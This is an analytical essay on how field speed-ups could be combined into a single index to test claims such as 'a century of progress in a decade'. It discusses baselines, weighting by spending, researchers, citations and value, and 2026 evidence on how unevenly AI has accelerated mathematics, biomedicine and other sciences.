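# Combining uneven progress across scientific fields into a single index

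## What would a single rate of scientific progress measure?

A compression claim is a prediction that a given number of years of progress will happen in less time. The best known is "a century in a decade". Such claims are common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), because many researchers expect AI systems to take over much of the work of science and to do far more of it than human scientists can. Checking such a claim would require a single rate of progress for all of science, including mathematics, medicine and physics. Governments publish comparable figures for prices and economic output, but there is no agreed figure for science.

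MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain the claim with a thought experiment in which every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 happens in the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. Every field moves ten times faster in this scenario, so measuring any one of them would give the overall rate, and there would be no need to decide how to combine them.

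A single rate is hard to define when fields speed up by different amounts, as people who make compression claims expect them to. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, and particle physics and drug development least, because the latter depend on slow or expensive experiments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the effect "varies by task and field". *When AI Meets Science* (2026) compares 46 scientific fields and shows that even the use of AI is uneven so far. Suppose that in ten years mathematics makes three centuries of progress and particle physics makes twelve years' worth. Whether "science" has advanced by a century depends on the rule for combining the two.

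MacAskill and Moorhouse write that overall progress follows the average rate across areas of technology, not the slowest rate, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy physics. They don't list the areas or say how much each one counts. To quantify the claim, they use total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital, which economists often use as a measure of technology. They warn in a footnote that one can't straightforwardly derive TFP growth from the average rates of progress, since a sector that becomes more productive may shrink as a share of the economy. The paper therefore uses two different ideas of the overall rate, and the two rates can differ.

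### Level, rate and speed-up

A field's level is how much it knows or can do at a given date. Its rate of progress is how much the level rises in a year. Its baseline rate is the rate at which it would have advanced without the acceleration that somebody wants to measure, and its field speed-up is one divided by the other:

field speed-up = rate of progress ÷ baseline rate

A field speed-up of 10 means that the field gets through ten baseline years of progress in one calendar year.

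Levels are hard to compare across fields because they are measured in different units. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tracked computing by the density of computer chips, which has doubled at regular intervals for decades, and farming by crop yields. For medicine it used years of life saved, according to a review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. There is no standard way to convert crop yields into years of life, and mathematics has no comparable unit at all. Every field publishes papers, but counting them treats each paper as an equal unit of knowledge. Citations only partly correct for this, and according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, neither papers nor citations are a good measure of how much a field knows.

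Dividing a field's current rate of progress by its normal rate cancels the units, so different fields can be compared. Suppose plant breeders normally raise wheat yields by 50 kilograms per hectare each year and now raise them by 250, while medical researchers normally add two months to life expectancy each year and now add ten. Both fields have a speed-up of 5. This means they make five baseline years of progress per calendar year, which is the same measure used in compression claims.

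However, the resulting figure of 5 doesn't show how much a year of wheat breeding is worth compared with a year of medicine, or how fast the field was moving before it sped up. A field that used to produce one major result every twenty years and now produces one every two has a speed-up of 10, even though it produces only five a decade.

### The choice of baseline

A small change in the baseline growth rate can change the result a lot, because the baseline is in the denominator. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario for the decade after AI matches the research effort of all human scientists, their model has TFP rising about fiftyfold. They use a baseline of 1.25% growth a year. A fiftyfold rise would take about 315 years at that rate, so they report more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. Another footnote in the same paper puts ordinary TFP growth at 1.5%. At that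 rate, the same rise would take about 263 years, so the decade would count as about fifty fewer years of progress even though the technology at the end of it is the same.

One difficulty is choosing which period of history to use as a baseline. The essay *Science is getting harder* discusses a 2018 survey in which scientists compared the importance of discoveries from different decades. Physicists favoured the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the twentieth century rated higher than the first. Opinions about the importance of single discoveries are only a loose guide to a field's rate of progress, but if they track it at all, physics would show a smaller speed-up against the 1920s than against the 1990s, and chemistry might show the reverse. Using "the last century" as the baseline averages over these differences without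 removing them.

A claim that many years of progress will be compressed into a few can be made more precise when it covers only one field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to do this for AI (METR, 2025). Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked forecasters how likely it was that some two-year period before 2029 would match the progress made from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The question has since appeared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. METR measured progress in "effective compute", the factor by which developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the newer model's performance using the older methods. If a later model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

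That unit is about as good as any science has, but applying it still required judgment. Two models of very different ability have no single test in common on which their performance could be called "the same", so METR imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Even so, some forecasters seem to have read the question differently from others. The choice of years also mattered. AI advanced unusually fast between 2018 and 2024, helped by investment that METR thought might be unsustainable, and tripling the pace of those years is much harder than tripling the pace of a slow period.

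The baseline is supposed to be the rate of progress that would have occurred without the acceleration, so the historical rate may be the wrong comparison. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The old rate would therefore have continued only if the number of researchers had kept growing, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline assumes that number grows 4% a year. Someone who expected the supply of scientists to level off would use a lower baseline and calculate a higher speed-up from the same events.

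*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines an "AI R&D progress multiplier" for research on AI software. If a company gets as much done in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without, the multiplier is 5. But once AI does most of the work, the result depends heavily on how many human researchers the imaginary company without AI would have. If a real company dismissed its redundant staff, its multiplier would rise sharply even though its AI hadn't changed. To avoid this, Kokotajlo and Lifland base the human workforce in the comparison on a projection of how one fictional company would have grown, which they call the "least bad" fix they have found.

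The second oddity is that some discoveries might be permanently beyond human researchers, which would make the baseline rate zero and the speed-up infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this, and suggest reading a multiplier of a million as a figure that "averages out" domains at a thousand, domains at much more and domains at infinity. An ordinary average can't do this, because one infinite member makes it infinite, however small that member's share. The remark is better read as an admission that the ratio doesn't measure anything in such domains.

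Laboratory science has a more concrete version of the same problem. A self-driving lab is a set of automated instruments in which an algorithm picks the next experiment. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected published values of the "acceleration factor", the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach some target divided by the number the algorithm needs. Like a field speed-up, it has no units. The values ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. At the low end, the reference was a human expert, who needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, while the algorithm needed ten. At the high end, the reference was random sampling, and an algorithm making thin metal films needed 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random picks.

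The task differed between those two cases too, so the reference can't explain the whole gap. One study in Adesiji and colleagues' collection, a search for tough mechanical structures, allows a cleaner comparison. Its acceleration factor is 18 if the target is the best result from a systematic grid of tests, and about 56 if the target is the algorithm's best result. None of these figures is a speed-up for materials science as a whole, since experiments are only part of research. A speed-up figure is meaningful only with a stated reference and goal.

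Comparing speed-ups across fields requires at least measuring every field against the same kind of baseline. A fivefold speed-up relative to the past century and a fivefold speed-up relative to a hypothetical present without AI are different quantities, and their average would be hard to interpret.

### Indexes and weights

An index is one number calculated from many. The most familiar is the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. Rents, bread prices and train fares change by different percentages, and the index combines these changes into one figure for inflation. Each item's weight is its share of the index, and the weights sum to one. In a price index, the weights come from what households spend. If rent is 30% of household spending and coffee is 1%, a 10% rise in rents raises the index by 3%, while the same rise in coffee prices raises it by 0.1%.

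An aggregate index of science would treat fields like the goods in a price index and field speed-ups like price changes. Whoever builds it has to make four choices.

A single index needs a weight for each field. Households show how much they value rent and coffee by what they pay for each, but nobody buys a basket of theorems and vaccines, so the weights for fields have to come from somewhere else. The index also needs a scale for counting progress. A linear scale counts equal amounts added as equal progress, while a log scale counts equal percentage gains. Economists tend to use percentages, but Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* column on the work of Bloom and colleagues objected to that habit, arguing that models of exponential growth should not be the default just because they are easy to write down.

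The builder of the index must also choose a kind of average. The arithmetic mean adds up the values and divides by their number, while other kinds give low values more influence. The remaining choice is how to treat slow fields. A stalled field can be counted as a small contribution to the total or as a constraint on the other fields, just as a drug designed in an afternoon still has to wait years for its clinical trials.

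### Five invented fields

A small example lets us try each choice on the same facts. Suppose that five fields each progress at a constant multiple of their baseline rate for ten years, with the same kind of baseline for each. The multiples are invented, though their order roughly follows what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Some people would dispute them. Amodei, for example, thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come ten or more times faster, while biomedicine is only 2 times faster here. The claim to test is that science as a whole has sped up tenfold, making a century of progress in a decade.

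| Field | Field speed-up | Baseline years of progress in ten years | Tenfold or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 500 | Yes |
| Computer science | 20 | 200 | Yes |
| Materials science | 5 | 50 | No |
| Biomedicine | 2 | 20 | No |
| Particle physics | 1 | 10 | No |

Mathematics and computer science pass the test. The other three fields fail it, and particle physics has not sped up at all. Someone who counts fields will say the claim has failed, three to two, while someone more impressed by the five centuries of mathematics may say it has been met by a wide margin. They agree on every figure in the table and disagree only about how to combine them.

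## How unevenly is AI speeding up different fields?

The five-field example used invented multiples because no measured ones seem to exist. By late 2026 researchers had instead published lists of results, times for single research tasks, counts of papers, and counts of papers that use AI. For some pairs of fields, this evidence shows which has sped up more, but not by how much.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

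The most striking results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's library. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that a separate check of all 175,187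 files found no errors.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch traced all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

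The reported total of 372 includes both full and partial solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems posed. Of the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Besides the withdrawn papers, 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

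Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do efficiently, has moved in much the same way. One of the 372 results proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. On 23 November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Song, 2026) settled a question that had been open for decades. Its algorithm finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, without random choices and in time proportional to the network's size. Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic version of P≠NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that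 researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s.

Leech and colleagues report that the October proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The size of the speed-up depends on how many of the 500 mathematicians would have solved in 2026 without AI. If they would have solved five, and still solved those five in addition to the 90, the total is 95 instead of five, a speed-up of 19. If they would have solved twenty, the speed-up is 5.5. Nobody knows the right baseline, but it can't be very high. For the speed-up to be only 2, mathematicians would have to solve 90 of these problems a year without AI, and at that pace they would finish the list in under six years.

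This calculation probably overstates how much AI has sped up mathematics. Problems get onto lists of famous open problems because people have failed to solve them, so the lists cover the work where human progress was slowest. Mathematicians also spend much of their time on work that these lists leave out, such as finding good definitions and simplifying old proofs.

Lists of results also count some progress twice. Two proofs of VP≠VNP appeared on the same day, and a list would count them as two results even though they prove the same theorem, with a somewhat stronger bound in Anthropic's. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis can't lie in the outer quarter of the strip already known to contain them. Leech and colleagues called its significance "unprecedented if true". 45 days later, Alpöge's proof made that theorem redundant by showing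 that all the zeros lie on the strip's centre line.

It is harder to judge whether a field has advanced when its members can't yet follow the new results. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the October release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, couldn't read the paper without help from AI. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. The level of mathematics jumped in the autumn of 2026 if it is defined as the set of statements known to be true, but it has risen less so far if it is defined as what mathematicians understand and can build on, and more of that rise may come over the following years.

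### Biomedicine

For biomedicine, the main evidence is about how long research tasks take. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided a research project into nine tasks: knowledge synthesis, hypothesis generation, experiment design, ethics approval, experiment execution, data analysis, interpretation of results, manuscript preparation and publication. They classed experiment execution as physical and the other eight as cognitive. They then searched the literature and extracted 20 reported acceleration factors from 16 publications.

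Most of the speedup factors were either below 3 or very high, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. At the low end, an AI tool cut the analysis of one kind of cell data from 10–20 minutes to 5. At the high end, an AI agent took about 5 minutes to do a genetic analysis that two bioinformatics facilities said takes them 10 to 12 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low group to estimate what current AI could deliver across a whole project, and chose 2x for both kinds of task. For a scenario with much more advanced AI, they used the high group and chose 25x for physical tasks and 100x for cognitive ones.

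The last two figures are scenario values, not upper limits, although the abstract puts "up to" before them. The team deliberately set them towards the cautious end of the reported range, in which some factors reach 300. The 2x is a 2025 estimate for the AI systems of that time, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

Some waiting can't be shortened at all, because cells divide and tumours grow at their own pace. The formula for the length of a project therefore has two parts:

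total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Hebenstreit and colleagues applied it to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes.

| | Physical work without AI | Physical work at 2x | Physical work at 25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work without AI | 36.0 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
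| Cognitive work at 2x | 24.0 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
| Cognitive work at 100x | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

With a 2x speed-up everywhere, the project runs about 1.8 times faster. With the highest factors, it runs 10 times faster, and biological waiting takes up 3 of the remaining 3.6 months. If that wait were 6 months instead of 3, the same factors would shorten the project to about 6.5 months, making it only 5.6 times faster.

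The tenfold figure also assumes that ethics approval, peer review and publication would become 100 times faster, because it counts them as cognitive tasks. That would shrink 24 months of cognitive work to about a week, in which a committee would have to approve the study and a journal would have to review and publish it. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a preprint takes 199 days to become a published paper. Most of this time is spent waiting. In one study peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten the wait unless the institutions changed as well.

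The team also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who judged the 25x and 100x factors against projects they had led. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary one, with a similar split between cognitive and physical work. All seven who answered on experiment design thought the factor too high, as did seven of eight for each of experiment execution and hypothesis generation. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people "simply take[s] a definite time". The researchers were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing manuscripts, and three of eight for publication.

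All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools a limit, which two rated moderate, four major and two crucial. Eight people are too few to settle anything, and they were making predictions. Still, they know which parts of such projects take the most time, and they were most doubtful about the experiments themselves.

Even a reliable measurement of task time would not be enough to estimate how much a field has sped up. One laboratory that runs experiments remotely for its customers reported that it generated publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, but that the time to publication only halved, from 1.96 years to one. In a protein engineering study that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, the project took six months, compared with six to twelve for a conventional one, so the speed-up was between 1 and 2. The researchers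 thought that better planning would raise it to 3–6, and continuous operation in the best case to roughly 15–50. All three estimates are for the same robots and algorithm, and they differ because of delays such as shipping.

Project time is also an imperfect measure of a field's progress. A laboratory that finishes projects twice as fast can run twice as many, but the later ones may be less valuable than the first.

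### Physics, chemistry, materials and social science

The 2026 evidence for physics is mostly about solving problems with known answers, and solving even all of them would not in itself add anything to physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts check the questions, reference answers and grading in six widely used physics benchmarks. Most of the supposed model errors they audited were faults in the benchmarks. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. The corrected scores exclude questions the experts couldn't repair, so the two sets of questions differ slightly. Such faults make it harder to rank fields by AI's test scores, because a field can look slow when its answer keys are wrong.

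In late October OpenAI announced discoveries in three fields, including theoretical physics, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ science discoveries in math, computer science and physics* (2026). The physics result is a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists already use this theory, and the proof needed no new measurement. Theoretical physics may therefore speed up much as mathematics does, while particle accelerators take as long to build as before. A single figure for physics would average theoretical and experimental progress together.

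The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that AI models now often replace slow simulations in chemistry and materials science. In weather research, which also relies on simulation, one AI model produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. Gains in laboratory work are more mixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a robotic system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speed-up of 1.7 times. Another ran 688 experiments in 8 days, against an estimated half a day each by hand, which works out to a speed-up of about 40 times. Much of that gain came from handling 16 samples in parallel, so a single experiment may not have finished any sooner.

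These figures cover about the same range as those for biomedicine, and as the acceleration factors of 1.3 to 100 that Adesiji and colleagues collected for self-driving labs, so they give no reason to rank chemistry above or below biomedicine. According to Stanford HAI, a recurring difficulty across the sciences is that AI can propose far more than scientists can feasibly test. If a chemist has ten thousand promising molecules but can make only fifty, the field moves faster to the extent that those fifty are better chosen than before.

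Evidence on the social sciences is very thin. Stanford HAI reports that AI's effect there has been slower to emerge, with linguistics among the exceptions, but adds that its datasets and benchmarks capture progress in these areas less well. AI's effect may therefore seem slower partly because it is poorly measured. For example, an economist who uses an AI model to clean data and write code may be working much faster, but none of these figures would show it.

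### What counts of papers can show

Counts of papers cover far more of science than any set of laboratory timings. In the largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI from their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with expert labels. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

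Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. The first figure compares two groups of people, so it doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Scientists who take up new methods early may also be more ambitious or better funded. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that the advantage remained. This makes it more likely that AI contributed to the difference, but the groups may still have differed in ways that their early careers didn't reveal.

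Suppose AI caused the whole difference. In a field where one scientist in ten uses it and each of those publishes three times as much, the total number of papers rises by only about 20%. Whether knowledge also rises by 20% depends on what the extra papers contain.

Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. They mapped papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, drew batches with and without AI, and measured how wide an area each batch covered. At the median, the AI batches covered 4.63% less area. Later papers that cited AI work also engaged with one another 22% less. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't measure how the range of topics in science as a whole has changed. In a preprint of the study, Hao and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of the narrowing and found that AI work is concentrated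 where data are plentiful, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. If that pattern holds, part of the unevenness between fields comes from how much data each had collected before AI arrived.

Gao and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying the use and potential benefits of artificial intelligence in scientific research*, analyzed 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 across 19 disciplines, including the social sciences and humanities. They measured each field's direct use of AI by how often its papers contain phrases typical of AI research, such as "deep learning". They measured AI's potential benefit to each field by how closely the tasks named in the field's paper titles, such as "detect object" or "improve prediction", match those named in the titles of AI papers and patents.

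Direct use of AI differed a lot between disciplines, while potential benefit differed little. If the measure of potential benefit is accurate, fields are unequal mainly because some took up AI sooner, and the gaps could close. But that measure only matches words in titles, and "improve prediction" might mean an afternoon of computing in one field and a five-year trial in another. The data also stop in 2019, before the current kind of AI existed.

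Which fields lead in AI use depends on the measure. Stanford HAI found that AI-related work made up 8.8% of papers in earth science in 2025, 6.5% in the life sciences and 5.8% in the physical sciences. Hao and colleagues found that since 1980 the share of papers using AI had risen least in geology, by a factor of about 11, and most in biology, by a factor of about 52. The categories don't match exactly, but the rankings probably differ mainly because one is by level and the other by growth.

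Neither ranking gave reason to expect what happened in mathematics. Hao and colleagues excluded mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields develop AI methods themselves. Stanford HAI counts mathematics among the physical sciences, which had the lowest share of the three groups. Searches for AI terms also miss a newer kind of use, in which a model helps produce the result but isn't part of the paper's subject. For example, the title of Song's paper on spanning trees contains no AI term, although an AI model supplied the main ideas.

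### Unevenness before AI

Fields advanced at very different rates long before anyone credited AI with speeding them up. In *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 technology domains and estimated how fast each one improves. They inferred the rates from how central a domain's patents are in the citation network, a method earlier work had tested on technologies with known performance records. The estimates range from 2% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 216% a year for a group of information systems. More than four-fifths of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, and the fastest depend mostly on software.

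These are technologies, not sciences, and an estimate from patents is less reliable than a direct measurement. But the spread matters when interpreting the evidence on AI. If software improves faster than surgical tools today, that alone doesn't show that AI has sped it up more, because software was already improving faster. Hardly any of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes a baseline rate for a whole field. When there is a baseline, it is usually the time a person would take to do one task.

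### Which fields can be ranked?

Mathematics and theoretical computer science seem to have sped up more than the parts of biomedicine that depend on living organisms. Even a generous guess at how fast mathematicians would have solved major open problems without AI implies a large speedup. In biomedicine, the estimate for 2025 AI was a speedup of about 2x on tasks that can be shortened at all, and less on whole projects. Stronger models have presumably raised that figure since then, but researchers still have to wait for mice to age and for three-month follow-ups to finish. A plausible reason for the difference is that a mathematical argument needs no experiment and a computer can check it within days.

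Within a field, it is also fairly safe to say that computational work has sped up more than bench work, and bench work more than studies of whole animals or patients. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect the same order in future, with computational and test-tube research coming closest to their highest speed-up factors. The speed-up for a biologist who analyses genomes may therefore be closer to a computer scientist's than to that of a colleague who runs clinical trials. This makes any list of fields somewhat arbitrary, because the speed-up of "biology" depends on how much of each kind of work the label covers.

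The order of most other fields is unknown. Chemistry, materials science and biomedicine have overlapping ranges of task times, and no study has timed comparable tasks in all three against the same kind of baseline. Earth science leads on one measure of AI use and comes last on another. There are almost no figures for the social sciences. Mathematics and theoretical computer science can't be ranked against each other, since many of the new theorems belong to both. Particle physics came last in the five-field example because its experiments are slow and expensive. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it by measuring the field's rate of progress.

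## How much should each field count?

Even with a reliable speed-up for every field, the overall rate would depend on the weights. Speed-ups are measured in baseline years, so a field's weight has to reflect how much one of its baseline years is worth relative to another field's. If a baseline year of biomedicine is worth ten times as much as one of particle physics, its weight should be ten times as large. Nobody has measured these values directly, so practical schemes use something easier to count.

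The table applies five weighting schemes to the five-field example, using the arithmetic mean each time. The speed-ups are still 50, 20, 5, 2 and 1. All the weights except the equal ones are invented.

| Weights by | Mathematics | Computer science | Materials science | Biomedicine | Particle physics | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 15.6 |
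| Research spending | 2% | 13% | 20% | 55% | 10% | 5.8 |
| Number of researchers | 6% | 20% | 20% | 46% | 8% | 9.0 |
| Citations | 5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 17.5% | 7.9 |
| Importance to other fields | 25% | 35% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 20.7 |

A century of progress in a decade requires an overall speed-up of 10, which two of the schemes reach and three do not. Most of the difference comes from the weight given to mathematics. Each percentage point of weight moved from biomedicine to mathematics adds 0.48 to the overall speed-up. Under the spending weights, raising mathematics from 2% to 11% at biomedicine's expense would be enough to reach 10.

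### Equal weights and field boundaries

Equal weights give the expected speed-up of a field picked at random from the list. This is useful for knowing how disciplines are doing on average, but it can give a strange picture of science as a whole. Mathematics alone contributes 10 of the 15.6, so the claim would be met even if the other four fields had made no progress. Equal weights also count a normal year of particle physics the same as a normal year of all biomedicine.

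A more serious problem is that the result depends on how the list divides science up. If we replace biomedicine with genetics, immunology, neuroscience, pharmacology and clinical medicine, each with the same speed-up of 2, there are nine fields and their mean is (50 + 20 + 5 + 5 × 2 + 1) ÷ 9, or 9.6. The claim was comfortably met before and is now narrowly missed, though no part of science has sped up or slowed down. Splitting mathematics into five instead would raise the mean to 30.9. With enough splitting, we could bring the mean as close to 2 or to 50 as we liked.

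No neutral list of fields exists to settle how much each should count. In *Average-Based Indicators at Different Aggregation Levels*, Herranz and Ruiz-Castillo (2011) studied about 3.6 million articles from 1998 to 2002, using a database that sorted them into 22 broad fields and 219 sub-fields. They found no generally agreed way to group the sub-fields into larger units, so they adapted a scheme from an earlier study, which had drawn on two others. The sub-fields also overlap, and about 42% of the articles belonged to more than one. Counting each article in full in every sub-field it belonged to raised the total by more than half, which would give extra weight to fields that share many papers with others.

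In the same study, Herranz and Ruiz-Castillo compared how often other papers cited articles from the United States and from the European Union. The American average was higher in all 22 broad fields, but in only 174 of the 219 sub-fields, or almost 80%. Using narrower fields therefore changed the result of counting fields, but it hardly changed the overall American lead. After adjusting for citation habits in each field, that lead was 25.7% with the broad fields and 24.7% with the sub-fields.

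This stability arises partly because the overall figure weighted each sub-field by its number of papers, so dividing a field also divided its weight. Spending weights have the same effect in the five-field example. If biomedicine is split from one field receiving 55% of the money into five branches receiving 11% each, the overall speed-up is still 5.8. This is a good reason to weight fields by some measure of their size, although we would still need to choose the measure.

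### Money and people

Spending weights show how much faster research has become for the average pound spent. A government might reasonably choose them to assess progress across its research portfolio. They give an index of only 5.8 in the example because more than half of the money goes to biomedicine, where progress has merely doubled.

Spending is a good measure of the value of progress only if a pound buys equally valuable progress in every field. This seems unlikely, because particle physicists need accelerators while many mathematicians need little more than a salary and a computer. If the price of magnets doubled, particle physics would count for more in the index even though its discoveries were no more important.

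Weighting fields by their number of researchers removes the effect of equipment costs. The index then gives the average speed-up across researchers' fields, which in the example rises to 9.0, just short of the claim. That average is well above the speed-up in most researchers' fields, because 54% of the example's invented researchers work in biomedicine or particle physics, where the speed-up is 2 or less.

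Weighting fields by headcount favours those where work is laborious. Bloom and colleagues found that chipmakers need ever more researchers to sustain the same pace of progress, which suggests that a field can grow in staff because progress has become harder. Its weight would then increase while each researcher achieved less. Headcounts also leave out AI systems. Once AI does most of the research in a field, the number of people employed there may be a very poor measure of how much a year of its progress is worth.

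### Papers and citations

If the five fields publish the same number of papers, weighting by papers gives the same 15.6 as equal weights. But fields differ in how readily they publish, and AI makes the problem worse. An OpenAI model produced hundreds of manuscripts for a single release, so a field could gain weight in the index just because its papers had become easier to write.

Citations give more weight to papers that other researchers use, but citation habits differ between fields. Herranz and Ruiz-Castillo found that the average article in molecular biology received 8.5 times as many citations as the average article in mathematics. The citation weights in the table use that ratio for biomedicine and mathematics. They are based on the assumptions that all five fields publish equal numbers of papers and that the other three fields receive 3.5 times as many citations per paper as mathematics.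 These weights cut the overall speed-up from 15.6 to 7.9.

Being cited 8.5 times as often doesn't necessarily make a paper in molecular biology 8.5 times as important. Citation rates differ widely even within a single discipline. *How To Count Citations If You Must* (Perry and Reny, 2016) reports that, at the top 50 American universities, economists who study the economy as a whole averaged 98 citations per paper, while those who study firms and industries averaged 55. Perry and Reny recommend dividing each paper's citations by the average in its field before comparing researchers from different fields.

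That adjustment makes sense for comparing people, but it defeats the purpose of weighting fields by citations. After the division, the papers in every field average a score of one, so a field's total score equals its number of papers and the example returns to 15.6. The adjustment removes any differences in importance along with the differences in citation habits, because citation counts alone can't separate the two.

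Perry and Reny also argue that virtually all citation indices can rank researchers but can't show that one is "worth twice as much" as another. Field weights need this kind of information, which a ranking can't provide. For example, giving biomedicine 40% and computer science 20% means that a baseline year of progress in biomedicine is worth two in computer science.

### Economic and social value

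Weights could instead come from estimates of research's value to society. This is closest to what most people who make compression claims seem to care about, since they usually go on to talk about cures and prosperity. But the estimates are very imprecise. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites estimates that £1 of research and development (R&D) can generate £5 to £20 of social value.

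That range is for R&D in general, not for separate fields. But if fields differed by the same factor of four, that could decide whether the claim succeeds. With the spending weights from the example, weighting by value gives an overall speed-up of 11.4 if each pound returns £20 in mathematics and computer science and £5 in the other three fields. If those returns are swapped, the speed-up is 3.5.

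A more detailed approach, called Science Rank, traces the value of inventions back to the science behind them. Martin (2026) describes it in *Spillovers from Science*, and developed it with Anna Valero, Arjun Shah and Dennis Verhoeven. It starts with the private value of patented inventions and follows citations through patents and papers, giving each scientific paper a share of the value of the inventions that build on it. Adding up these shares by field would give each field a weight measured in money.

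Such weights would count only the value that reaches patents. They would give no credit to a theorem that no patent builds on, or to a discovery that saved lives by persuading people to wash their hands. Private value is what an invention is worth to its owner, which may be much less than what it is worth to patients. The weights would also reflect older science more than recent science, because inventions can take years to follow from the research.

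The fields' weights can also depend on whose benefit the index counts. According to Martin, the United States keeps nearly 70% of the spillovers from its research, South Korea keeps 30%, and most other countries keep less than 20%. Leaving out benefits to foreigners would therefore greatly change a national index for one of those countries, unless every field lost the same share abroad.

### Importance to other fields

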